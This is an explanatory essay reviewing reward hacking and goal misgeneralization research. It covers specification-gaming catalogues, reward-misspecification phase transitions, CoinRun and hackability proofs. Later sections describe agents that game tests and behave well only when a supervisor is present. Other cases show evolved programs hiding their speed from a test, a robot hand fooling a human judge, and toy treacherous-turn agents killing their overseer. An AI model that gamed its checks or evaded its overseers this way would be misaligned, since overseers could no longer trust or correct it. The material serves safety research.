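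The NetHack agent had a wrong goal and pursued it through several steps, so it gets the full point for competence. It gets only half a point for visibility, since an observer would need to know the game well to understand what the agent was doing. Earlier algorithms in the same environment had missed this exploit, and the researchers suspect that their algorithm found it by exploring more deeply. Krakovna and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a very good algorithm might find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. So even if an environment has never caused trouble, its users can't assume it will be safe with a better agent.

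The last case involved a real machine, a type of fusion reactor called a tokamak, at the Swiss Plasma Center. Researchers trained a neural network to control its magnetic coils. The network held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists hadn't thought possible. But it did so partly by using coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, recalls that the physicists agreed it was a new control strategy and asked the team never to use it again, because they were afraid something would break. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully.

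### How the cases score

The marks below are judgement calls, and a reader could reasonably change several of them by half a point.

| Case | Wrong goal, pursued competently | Visible to an observer | Traced to the objective | Lesson beyond the bug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Tetris pause | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 3 |
| Aircraft brake | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 2½ |
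| Hide-and-seek | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3½ |
| Doom fireballs | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3½ |
| StarCraft units leaving the field | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 3 |
| NetHack hallucination | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 3½ |
| Tokamak coils | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Anyone watching could see five of the eight failures, and experts could recognize the other three without inspecting a neural network's internals, which supports the case for early warning. The first column is less encouraging, because only the boat and the NetHack agent combined a clearly wrong goal with real competence. Several of the others had a good goal but a faulty simulator. A developer who sees an agent pass through a wall learns that the simulator has a bug, but may learn very little about how the agent would behave once the bug is fixed.

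The third column is perfect partly because researchers tend to publish an anecdote only once they understand it. Puzzling failures are therefore rarer in print than in laboratories, though a few have been published. Dharna and colleagues describe a robotics experiment in which a program that set the difficulty for two competing agents made things easier for one of them. The researchers never fully worked out how the program told the two apart.

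An agent playing the Atari game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the score climb, which raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. The researchers couldn't explain why the game did this. Lehman and colleagues report that the game's original developers, who had made a different version, didn't know about the bug.

### Who keeps the record

Three collections hold most of these stories. Krakovna started her list in April 2018 with 30 examples merged from earlier lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others. Anyone can submit an example through an online form, and Krakovna decides whether it is specification gaming or just a surprising result. The list grew to about 60 examples by April 2020. A copy from April 2024 has 62 entries, and in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* she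 says there are over 70 empirical examples.

Lehman and colleagues collected their stories by writing to the mailing lists of researchers who work on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and published 32. The contributors of the selected stories became co-authors, so people who had seen the events could check the text. Only two of the paper's four categories are failures, and the other two cover legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations and results that resemble biology.

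*AI Finds A Way* is a sequel that extends that paper to the rest of machine learning. Of its 26 anecdotes, 16 are newly documented accounts from the scientists themselves, and the rest come from interviews and publications. It concentrates on surprises that came up while researchers were trying to do something else, and mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone. As in the earlier paper, some of the anecdotes are successes. It also has an online repository for new cases.

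Adding the three totals would count some cases more than once. Krakovna credits Lehman and colleagues for more than a dozen entries on her list, and she and Lehman are both authors of *AI Finds A Way*. CoastRunners, hide-and-seek and the fireballs appear both on her list and in the 2026 paper.

The collections also cover more than reinforcement learning. About 25 of the 62 entries in the 2024 copy of Krakovna's list come from artificial evolution, and a few come from programs that neither evolve nor learn from reward. The evolved examples are still evidence that optimizing a score will find its loopholes. They are weaker evidence about an agent that learns during its own lifetime, because creatures can evolve to twitch without learning anything about their surroundings.

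### Failures that nobody noticed

Every entry in the catalogues is a failure that someone noticed. If F failures occurred, developers noticed a fraction v of them, and a fraction r of those were catalogued, then the catalogue has N = F × v × r entries. Early warning depends on v, but a reader knows only N. Sixty-two entries could be most of the failures that ever happened or a small share of thousands.

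The StarCraft and NetHack teams both believed at first that training had gone well, and they learned otherwise by looking at what the agents were doing. Other teams have presumably seen a good score and not checked the agents' behavior. Any failures they missed would never reach a catalogue, and those are the failures that should worry someone who is counting on early warning.

There are two decent replies to this. First, even without a denominator, the catalogues show that weak agents fail openly, in many environments and under many training methods, without any prompting. Second, visible failures go unreported too. Lehman and colleagues say that most surprising results in their field went unpublished because researchers treated them as annoying bugs and fixed them. They believe that the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select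 for and what they selected for. If so, r is small, and there are many more visible failures than the lists suggest.

A contest gives a better idea of how common these failures are, because the organizers don't choose entries for being funny. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters for points instead of trying to win. This doesn't give a percentage, but it suggests that such failures aren't rare. Researchers could estimate v by picking finished agents at random from published work, watching them play and counting the failures that the original teams missed.

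### Agents that didn't know anyone was watching

The CoastRunners agent drove its boat in circles in plain view because it had no model of anyone watching it. The record of such agents is therefore no guide to an agent that understands its developers. But the forecast concerns the stage when agents are still weak, and the old agents are a good match for that stage. Their failures don't show how long it would last.

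An agent that knows nothing about its observers can still end up with a failure they don't notice, simply because the failures they did notice lost it reward. Feldt's software had no information about Feldt, yet its failure looked like a success. In another experiment, a robot hand learned to fool a human judge about whether it was holding an object, without understanding what a judge was.

Another common complaint is that these are toy problems, and that the real world has no simulator bugs to exploit. Krakovna and colleagues reply that an agent exploiting a bug is exploiting a false assumption about how the task works, and that designers make such assumptions everywhere. Their hypothetical example is a traffic management system whose designers assumed, perhaps without thinking about it, that the software routing the traffic had no security holes.

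The tokamak supports them, and so does an older experiment with physical circuits. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was jumping around. It had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from computers in the laboratory. The scoring program checked the output for only two milliseconds at a time, and over that interval the amplified signal was steady enough to score well.

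### Why Go and chess left so few failures

The strongest agents are nearly absent from the catalogues. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a move so unconventional that some Go players thought its operator had made a mistake. The move helped win the game, and professionals now use the idea. During 40 days of training, its successor AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for better ones. Krakovna and colleagues place AlphaGo's move on the same spectrum as the flipped Lego block. Both were unexpected ways of getting reward, but AlphaGo's was brilliant because the reward in Go was correctly specified.

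The reward in Go or chess is very hard to game, because winning is exactly what the designers want and a program the agent can't alter applies the rules that determine who has won. More training therefore makes the agent better at the real task. When the score has a loophole, the agent tends to learn to exploit it instead. The CoastRunners boat, for example, got extremely good at circling a lagoon and never learned to race. This biases the record, because rewards without loopholes produce strong agents, so the strong agents people know about had little opportunity to show a wrong goal. Their good behaviour is almost no evidence about whether strength makes agents safer, or whether a strong agent with a bad reward would fail visibly.

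Even board games are safe only if the agent can't exploit any part of the setup. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One program evolved to request moves very far away. When its opponents' programs tried to expand their stored board to include the distant square, they ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. Krakovna's list also includes an attempt to rebuild AlphaGo in which the agent learned to pass forever if passing was allowed.

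The need for clean rewards is plausibly a reason for optimism when loopholes ruin performance, as in CoastRunners. Developers would have to close such loopholes before they could build anything powerful, and they would see many failures along the way. But the tokamak controller did the job its developers had set, and its reward did not measure the strain on the machine. Physicists caught the failure because they knew what the coils were for and happened to be present.

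## Testing whether failures grow gradually or suddenly

Each entry in the catalogues describes one agent at one level of skill, so the catalogues can't show how a failure changes as an agent improves. Researchers can foresee a strong agent's failure from a weak agent's behavior only if the weak agent makes a smaller version of the same mistake. To find out whether it does, they have to give the same faulty reward to agents of different skill levels.

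### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran this experiment in four simulated environments. In the first, the agent controls a few of the cars on a highway. In the second, it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane. In the fourth, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.

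"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" trained agents on nine proxy rewards and scored them on a true reward not used in training. Some proxies gave the wrong weights to the right considerations, some measured something different from the true reward, and others measured the right thing in too small an area.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
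| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, sharply |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes, sharply |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
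| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, without a sharp drop |

The true reward fell in five of the nine settings. In four of those, it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Using the wrong weights in the reward lowered the true reward in one of four settings, while measuring a different or narrower quantity lowered it in four of five, though nine settings are too few to establish a general rule.

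The experimenters varied ability mainly through network size, changing the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. They also varied it in three other ways, each in one environment. More training in Riverraid raised both the proxy and true rewards at first, then lowered the true reward. Finer control over acceleration in traffic left the proxy reward about the same and reduced the true reward. More random testing for COVID, which gave the agent a better picture of the outbreak, slightly reduced the true reward. The Riverraid result came from the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. That proxy had caused no trouble when only network size changed, so the count of five depends partly on which ability the experimenters chose to increase.

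### The car that stopped merging

In the clearest of the sharp drops, the agent drives a car that has to merge onto a highway where a model of human driving controls the other cars. The true reward depends on average commute time, and the proxy replaces it with average speed, a measure that sounds almost interchangeable.

They differ in this example, which uses invented numbers. Nine cars are on the highway and the agent's car is on the ramp. If it merges, the others have to make room, and all ten travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine travel at 25.

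- **Merging:** the average speed is 20, and everyone covers a kilometre in 50 seconds.
- **Stopping:** the average speed is (9 × 25 + 0) / 10 = 22.5. Nine cars cover the kilometre in 40 seconds. If the tenth waits for ten minutes, the average trip takes (9 × 40 + 600) / 10 = 96 seconds.

Stopping raises the proxy by an eighth and nearly doubles the average commute. At these speeds, it raises the proxy whenever there are more than four cars on the highway, regardless of the size of the agent's network. The reward was therefore flawed from the beginning, but the smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, and only the larger ones learned to stop. Pan and colleagues found where the behaviour switched but don't explain why something as simple as stopping needed a bigger network.

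A developer who had tested only the small agents would have had no failure to extrapolate from, because those agents' cars merged properly. That makes early warning harder, but a sudden failure can still be obvious. Once the switch happened, anyone watching could see a car parked on the ramp while highway traffic moved past it, and this agent had no means of hiding the failure.

The COVID failure would have been harder to spot. The larger agent imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, before intensive care units had filled up, which kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. It did worse only on political cost, because strict rules without visible illness may cause unrest. Whether the glucose agent failed is even more debatable. Larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the patient's risk, but the true reward in that setting was the patient's expected cost.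 At the paper's prices, $1,350 for an emergency visit and 32 cents for a unit of insulin, one avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units. The larger agent's treatment was still more expensive, though many patients would choose it anyway. These two results are evidence that stronger agents neglect whatever the proxy leaves out, but neither resembles a machine running out of control.

Improvement also helped in some cases. Riverraid agents rewarded for surviving without shooting flew better as their networks grew, and their game scores rose too, although some found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

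### Trying to detect the switch

A bad proxy reward can still correlate with the true reward early in training, so checking for that correlation may not catch it. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs, once with less than 1% of training complete and again when the proxy reward peaked. It was positive in nearly every setting, including most of those where the true reward later fell. Only the merging agent trained on average speed had a negative correlation.

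They also built Polynomaly, a benchmark for detectors that try to catch bad agents without access to the true reward. A detector compares an unknown policy's choices with those that one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, makes in the same situations. The more the choices differ, the more suspicious the unknown policy looks. The benchmark contains 74 policies from five settings, and one of the researchers labelled 38 of them problematic.

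The score is the probability that a detector rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The three detectors in the main comparison scored between 45.2% and 88.9%, and each fell below 60% in at least one setting. On the merging agents trained on average speed, they scored 52.7%, 55.4% and 71.4%. The detector that did best on COVID scored 88.1% there but 57.1% on the agents whose speed reward covered only the merge.

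That makes the detectors a poor safeguard, since a developer with a new task wouldn't know which one to use. The detectors also flag difference from a trusted policy, and a policy can differ because it is better. None of the 74 policies had been trained against the detectors, and Pan and colleagues warn that an agent trained that way would put the detectors under pressure that these tests don't include.

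### Why another patch may not be enough

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the general condition for this sort of trouble. Write J(π) for the return that a policy π can expect. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

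This means that switching from π to π′ improves the score but worsens the outcome. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but the proxy reward is 1 for any clean room.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic and the bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |
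| Clean only the kitchen | 1 | 3 |

The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is hackable. If the owner valued the kitchen at 2 instead of 3, the proxy would be safe for any robot that either cleans a room or leaves it alone. No one can tell from the proxy alone which of these owners the robot is working for.

The example also shows how a flaw in the proxy can have no effect until the agent becomes more capable. If the robot has time for only one room, the proxy rates every room equally, so it never ranks a worse option above a better one. A faster robot, with time for either the two rooms upstairs or the kitchen, will go upstairs. The reward is the same in both cases, and only the set of available policies has grown. Pan and colleagues similarly define an agent's optimization power as the range of policies that its training can effectively search.

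Skalse and colleagues then prove that if the set includes every policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases. Either it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards rates all policies the same. This follows because expected return adds up the reward for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there (with later visits discounted). Adjusting a randomizing policy slightly can shift those frequencies in any direction the environment permits. Outside the two uninteresting cases, some such shift raises the expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

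Suppose the owner values all three rooms at 1 and the proxy omits the kitchen. That proxy is safe as long as the robot makes all-or-nothing choices. But a robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else earns 0.5 on both rewards, while one that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy. Comparing only policies that score well on the proxy does not solve the problem. A finite list of policies can, because every such list allows a nontrivial unhackable pair of true and proxy rewards.

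Each patch in the debugging loop replaces one proxy with another. By the theorem, a reversed pair remains unless the new proxy ranks every policy correctly, so a long run of successful fixes can't prove that none is left. Patching may still be useful, because a reversal counts under the theorem even if the owner loses only a thousandth of a clean room, and the theorem doesn't cover whether training would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative for this reason.

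But patches do change which flaws remain. Developers remove the exploits that their current agents find, so finding the ones that are left is more likely to take a more skilled agent or a more imaginative tester.

### A patch that worked, mostly

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a gridworld small enough to follow a patch in detail. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid that contains four pieces of dirt and a bin. The proxy reward is a cheap sensor's count of the squares that don't look dirty, and the true reward is the number of pieces that reach the bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover the dirt with a rug.

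After training on the sensor's count, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 and delivered nothing. Covering dirt takes one action, which a robot trying things at random soon finds, whereas a delivery takes a series of correct moves. Because the exploit was easier than the job, the failure appeared before the robot had learned to do the job.

Osei then added a penalty for every piece of dirt the robot covered and for any piece it was still carrying when time ran out. These are the only ways in this grid to raise the sensor's count without a delivery, so the rise in the count exactly equals deliveries plus penalized events. The retrained robot again scored 23, used no rugs and delivered two pieces.

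According to Osei, the robot had also stopped abandoning dirt. But the paper's figures for that run are a rise of 3, two deliveries and one penalized event. No rugs were in use, so the penalized event must be a piece of dirt that the robot picked up and never delivered. The patch removed the conspicuous exploit, but the less conspicuous one still happened once.

The penalty may not account for all of the improvement, either. The second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards its old level. Both robots also worked on a single fixed layout. Most importantly, Osei could list every exploit because the grid allowed only two, whereas the developers of a general agent would have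 to write their penalties without such a list.

### The coin at the end of the level

All these failures began with a faulty reward, but goal misgeneralization can occur without one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of it in trained agents. It used CoinRun, a platform game whose levels are generated by a program so that an agent can't simply memorize them. The agent starts at the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

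For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent had learned to go right, so it still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

Nobody could have discovered this by watching the training, because running to the end and fetching the coin were the same behaviour there. Both goals led to the same reward on every level, so the reward did not favour the intended one. The two goals would lead to different behaviour only in situations the agent had not yet met.

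Even the test score can mislead readers into thinking an agent has mostly learned what it should. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent picked it up in 55.50%. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the difference.

Langosco and colleagues use a formal test to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. They compare how probable the agent's behaviour would be under two mixtures of policies, one of policies that optimize some reward and one of policies that optimize nothing in particular. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and the first mixture explains its behaviour better. An agent that falls into the first pit does not meet these conditions, because it is too weak to reveal what it was heading for. An agent therefore needs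 a minimum level of skill before it can provide this kind of warning.

Their other experiments produced different versions of the error. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A third was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce in training. It came to pursue keys for their own sake, not just as a means of opening chests. When keys became plentiful, it tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

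Looking inside the CoinRun agent might not have shown what it would do, because its policy and value function had learned different substitutes for the coin. The policy relied on direction, while the value function relied on location. A developer who examined only one part of a brain-like AGI could similarly misjudge what the whole system would do.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coin over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The maze required more variation, because the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. Developers also have to know which feature to vary, and here they knew because they had deliberately designed the training environments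 to cause the error.

### What more varied training might encourage

Training agents in more varied environments may fix the coin error, but recent work suggests it could encourage another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from four organizations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which an agent works out what the scoring process rewards and does that, whatever the task is supposed to be.

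The intuition rests partly on counting updates. A thousand training updates in one environment can all strengthen a habit like running right. If the same thousand are spread over a hundred environments, each local habit gets ten, while a strategy that works in every environment still gets all thousand. *Physics of RL*, a post that works through a toy model, reaches a similar hypothesis. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough, and each further tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying diversity by roughly the same factor.

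Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, supply an equation that helps explain why such a change might look abrupt. Let s be how strongly an attempt shows some trait, and ω the factor by which one training update changes that attempt's probability. If the trait score of each attempt stays fixed, the average level T of the trait changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The trait spreads if training makes the attempts that show it more likely, even if the trait isn't part of the reward. This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies an attempt's probability is p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀), where p is the share of attempts with the trait, and ω₁ and ω₀ are the average factors for attempts with and without it. It is tiny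 while p is near zero.

Suppose 0.1% of attempts involve reward-seeking, and each update makes them 10% more likely relative to the rest. Under this constant pressure, the share takes about 24 updates to reach 1%, and someone who read a hundred attempts during that time would usually find one or none. The share reaches 50% after another 48 updates and 99% after 48 more. Some sudden failures may therefore follow a long period in which the behavior is rare, when developers could detect it by searching for rare attempts instead of watching an average. The traffic result doesn't show whether such a search would have worked in that case, because it compares separate agents of different sizes, not stages of one agent's training.

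How far this applies to agent-first AI is uncertain, because the experiments so far mostly concern language models. Even for those, the evidence is mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to reproduce in an open model an effect that Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) had reported. There is also a reason to expect failures to appear late. In a toy experiment without a language model, Soubki and colleagues found that a trait could not spread unless it appeared in at least one attempt. An agent that has never encountered a grader can't yet reason about one. Even a planner like MuZero couldn't raise its reward by influencing people until its predictions included them, and by then it would have some of the knowledge it needs to mislead them.

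### Which errors would show early

How soon an error shows depends on how hard the exploit is for the agent to learn, compared with learning to do the job as intended and learning to mislead the people who check its work.

When an exploit is easier to learn than the intended task, the agent learns the exploit first. The robot found the rug before it found the bin, and the CoastRunners boat circled in a lagoon instead of learning to race. Developers who look at the agent's behaviour are very unlikely to miss these errors, because the agent never becomes good at what they wanted. Agent-first systems would probably produce many errors of this kind.

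If the exploit is harder than the job, the agent does the job properly until it reaches some threshold, and then stops. This happened in the traffic case, and three other settings in the same study also had sharp drops. The small agent's good record is therefore no evidence of how the large one will behave. Developers still get a warning if the threshold comes before the agent can mislead them, but they may already have put the agent to work by then, and the first failure may do real damage.

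Wrong goals like the one in CoinRun can show in a very weak agent, because the only threshold is enough skill to pursue a goal at all. They can show as soon as somebody moves the coin, so whether they show early depends more on the testers than on the agent.

The errors that can't appear early are those where the exploit requires understanding people, such as winning a good rating by persuading the rater instead of doing the work. If an agent were trained to seek reward in many environments, and honest work were the best available way to score in all of them, it would pass every test its developers gave it, however varied. It would behave differently only once it could raise its score more easily by influencing the developers than by doing the work.

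## Finding when an agent begins to mislead its observers

An agent doesn't have to understand people to mislead them. In the simplest case it gets a lucky pass, where its behaviour satisfies a test by coincidence. The CoinRun agent got lucky passes throughout its training because it ran to the right and the coin happened to be there. In trained concealment, training strengthens a behaviour because it passes a test it should fail, although the agent has no idea what a test is. Planned deception is much more demanding, because the agent has to predict what its developers would notice and how they would react, and choose its actions accordingly.

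The forecast of early warning assumes that a weak agent can't plan a deception. That is plausible, but observers can still miss a failure if the agent passes a test by luck or has learned in training to conceal the failure, and both take hardly any intelligence.

### Fooling a test without knowing about it

Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which a whole population of programs passed a test by luck. GenProg repairs buggy software by evolution, breeding from the candidates that pass the most tests. In some experiments it compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, though they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and with nothing to compare against, every candidate got full marks, including those that had done nothing unusual.

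Charles Ofria's digital organisms are a clear case of trained concealment. They were small programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, and so replicated faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. To keep this speed advantage from affecting the results, he tried to stop replication rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

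Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually realized that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop replicating, so they looked harmless in the test and replicated faster everywhere else.

He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but the rates kept rising. The mutants could no longer recognize the test, but they now performed the tasks only some of the time, so enough of them survived it by luck. Suppose a mutant performs a task with probability p. It survives the test with probability 1 − p, and afterwards gets the extra speed on a fraction p of its chances. Its average gain is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is zero if it always or never performs the task and highest when p is one half. Ofria finally stopped the rise by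 tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

His test caught the mutants that did not hide their speed, so the ones it missed could spread. He found out because he was also tracking the replication rate of the main population, where organisms could not benefit from replicating fast without appearing fast.

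### The hand that seemed to hold the ball

The robot hand fooled the person who was judging it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the training method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It replaces a hand-written reward with one learned from human judgements, and runs three processes in parallel.

1. The agent acts, and training strengthens whatever earns a high predicted reward.
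2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A neural network adjusts its reward predictions to fit all the choices people have made so far.

If R_A and R_B are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the network assumes that a person will prefer clip A with probability

P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If people pick a real grasp over a near miss nine times in ten, the best fit makes the difference in predicted reward, R_A − R_B, equal to ln 9, or about 2.2. That difference pushes the agent towards grasping. But OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects and instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. When two clips look the same, each gets about half the votes and the predicted rewards come out equal, so the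 agent gains no extra reward by learning the harder behaviour.

The method allows for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random errors average out over hundreds of comparisons, but a misleading camera angle produces the same error every time. Krakovna and colleagues point out that more feedback can correct a faulty reward model. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. New judgements could fix that because anyone could see the problem. With the hand, more judgements from the same camera would only have confirmed the mistake. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

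### Behaving well only under supervision

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a task in which the agent can tell whether a supervisor is watching. The agent loses one point per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal square. The shorter route crosses a yellow tile that the supervisor wants it to avoid. The supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent loses 30 points for crossing the tile only in those episodes.

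The researchers trained two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, with 20 random starts. Both learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. Someone who watched only the supervised episodes would have seen nothing wrong with either agent. Leike and colleagues compare this to the diesel cars that ran differently during emissions tests, although engineers had programmed the cars to do that.

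Each agent had an input that was on or off, and learned by trial and error that the yellow tile brought a penalty when the input was on. Neither had a model of a supervisor. The failure was also easy to find, because a recording of the unsupervised episodes would have shown it.

The paper suggests random inspections, modeled on Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison in which inmates always feel that someone may be watching. If the agent can't tell whether the supervisor is there, and the supervisor is present with probability q, crossing the tile loses the agent 30q points on average. A shortcut that saves two steps then lowers its average score whenever q is above one in fifteen. Ofria's organisms couldn't recognize his second test either, but they took the risk anyway. Cheats can spread through a population even if half of them are caught, provided the other half multiply fast enough, so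 the same inspection can deter a single agent and fail against an evolving population.

Hiding the supervisor changes what the agent does, but not what it would do if it could tell whether the supervisor was present. If developers hid the supervisor well, the agent would take the long route every time, and they would lose their evidence of a problem.

### Toy models of a treacherous turn

In *A toy model of the treacherous turn* (2016), the researcher Stuart Armstrong tried to reduce the idea to its simplest parts, using characters from a Legend of Zelda game. An agent, L, wants hearts. A shopkeeper, S, wants crystals and gives L a heart from a machine for each crystal it delivers. L could take hearts from the machine itself, so S stands behind a wall of ice with a button that kills L, with a heavy penalty in hearts. But some crystals are also behind ice, so S has to let L carry a bow that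 can break the ice but can also kill S.

Armstrong then describes how L might come to turn against S, in a scenario he reasoned through but did not test. L evolves by mutation, and versions that please S get copied more often. Some mutants learn that mild rudeness to other agents gets crystals faster. S takes rudeness as a bad sign and shuts down the agents that show it, so the most successful versions are rude in ways that S can't detect. Further selection improves the hiding, and eventually L uses the same mechanisms to hide something dangerous.

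Most of the important steps are assumptions, and Armstrong labels seven of them. He assumes, for example, that S can't follow everything L does, that small deceptions lead to large ones, and that L eventually becomes strong enough to win. He also gives L a secret "cheat code" that kills S and that S can't tell from harmless ones. He does argue for the order of events. An agent that became dangerous before it could hide would be shut down at once, so in his model the ability to hide has to come first. Yet the hiding begins with open rudeness that S catches and punishes, so the story includes a very small early failure.

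In an earlier Armstrong problem, from 2015, an agent pushes blocks around a small grid. *AI Risk Demos*, on Gwern Branwen's website, uses such models to argue that a bad outcome doesn't require an AI with evil intent, since the simplest training methods can lead to that outcome on their own.

Michaël Trazzi's *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn* turns the Zelda story into a program that an agent can play. Each episode lasts 200 steps. For the first 100, an arrow shot at the shopkeeper has a 50% chance of killing him, and the agent loses 10 points if it misses. Then the agent receives a "bow of light" that never misses. The agent gains 1 point for each heart and loses 100 for touching the heart machine while the shopkeeper is alive.

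These numbers are almost enough to produce the turn. With the weak bow, the agent misses once on average before each kill, so it loses about 10 points for a heart worth 1. The map resets after every heart, so it would face the same loss for the next one. The bow of light removes that loss. After about 2,000 episodes, the agent delivered crystals for the first half of each episode and killed the shopkeeper in the second half.

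Trazzi built in the sudden gain in strength, the penalties for attacking too early, and an input that tells the agent which bow it has. He acknowledges that the agent did not model the shopkeeper or conceal anything. One reader objected that a real treacherous turn has to work the first time, while this agent learned by misbehaving over many trials, and suggested that Goertzel's prediction described the result better. That seems right, because the agent had to attack early and be penalised before it could learn not to, and anyone watching those episodes would have seen it shoot at its supervisor.

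Another reader defended the demonstration and suggested thinking of the first 1,999 episodes as happening in the agent's mind, before it made its real decisions in the last one. Trazzi's agent had no world model, but an agent whose world model included a reasonably accurate shopkeeper could make its failed attempts in its mind, where nobody would see them. It would still need to get the knowledge for that model from somewhere, and Trazzi mentions experience, reading, and watching how overseers behave elsewhere.

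Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that Trazzi's agent had memorized one fixed sequence of moves and failed completely if it started from a different square. When they varied the layout and trained neural networks instead, the treacherous turn did not appear. Once a network had learned to do the shopkeeper's job, it stopped exploring and never found the alternative, which gave a higher reward. The researchers produced the behaviour only by deliberately training a network to do it. This is some evidence that a treacherous turn doesn't arise easily in simple agents. But these agents missed the alternative because they were poor at exploring, and developers are trying hard to improve exploration.

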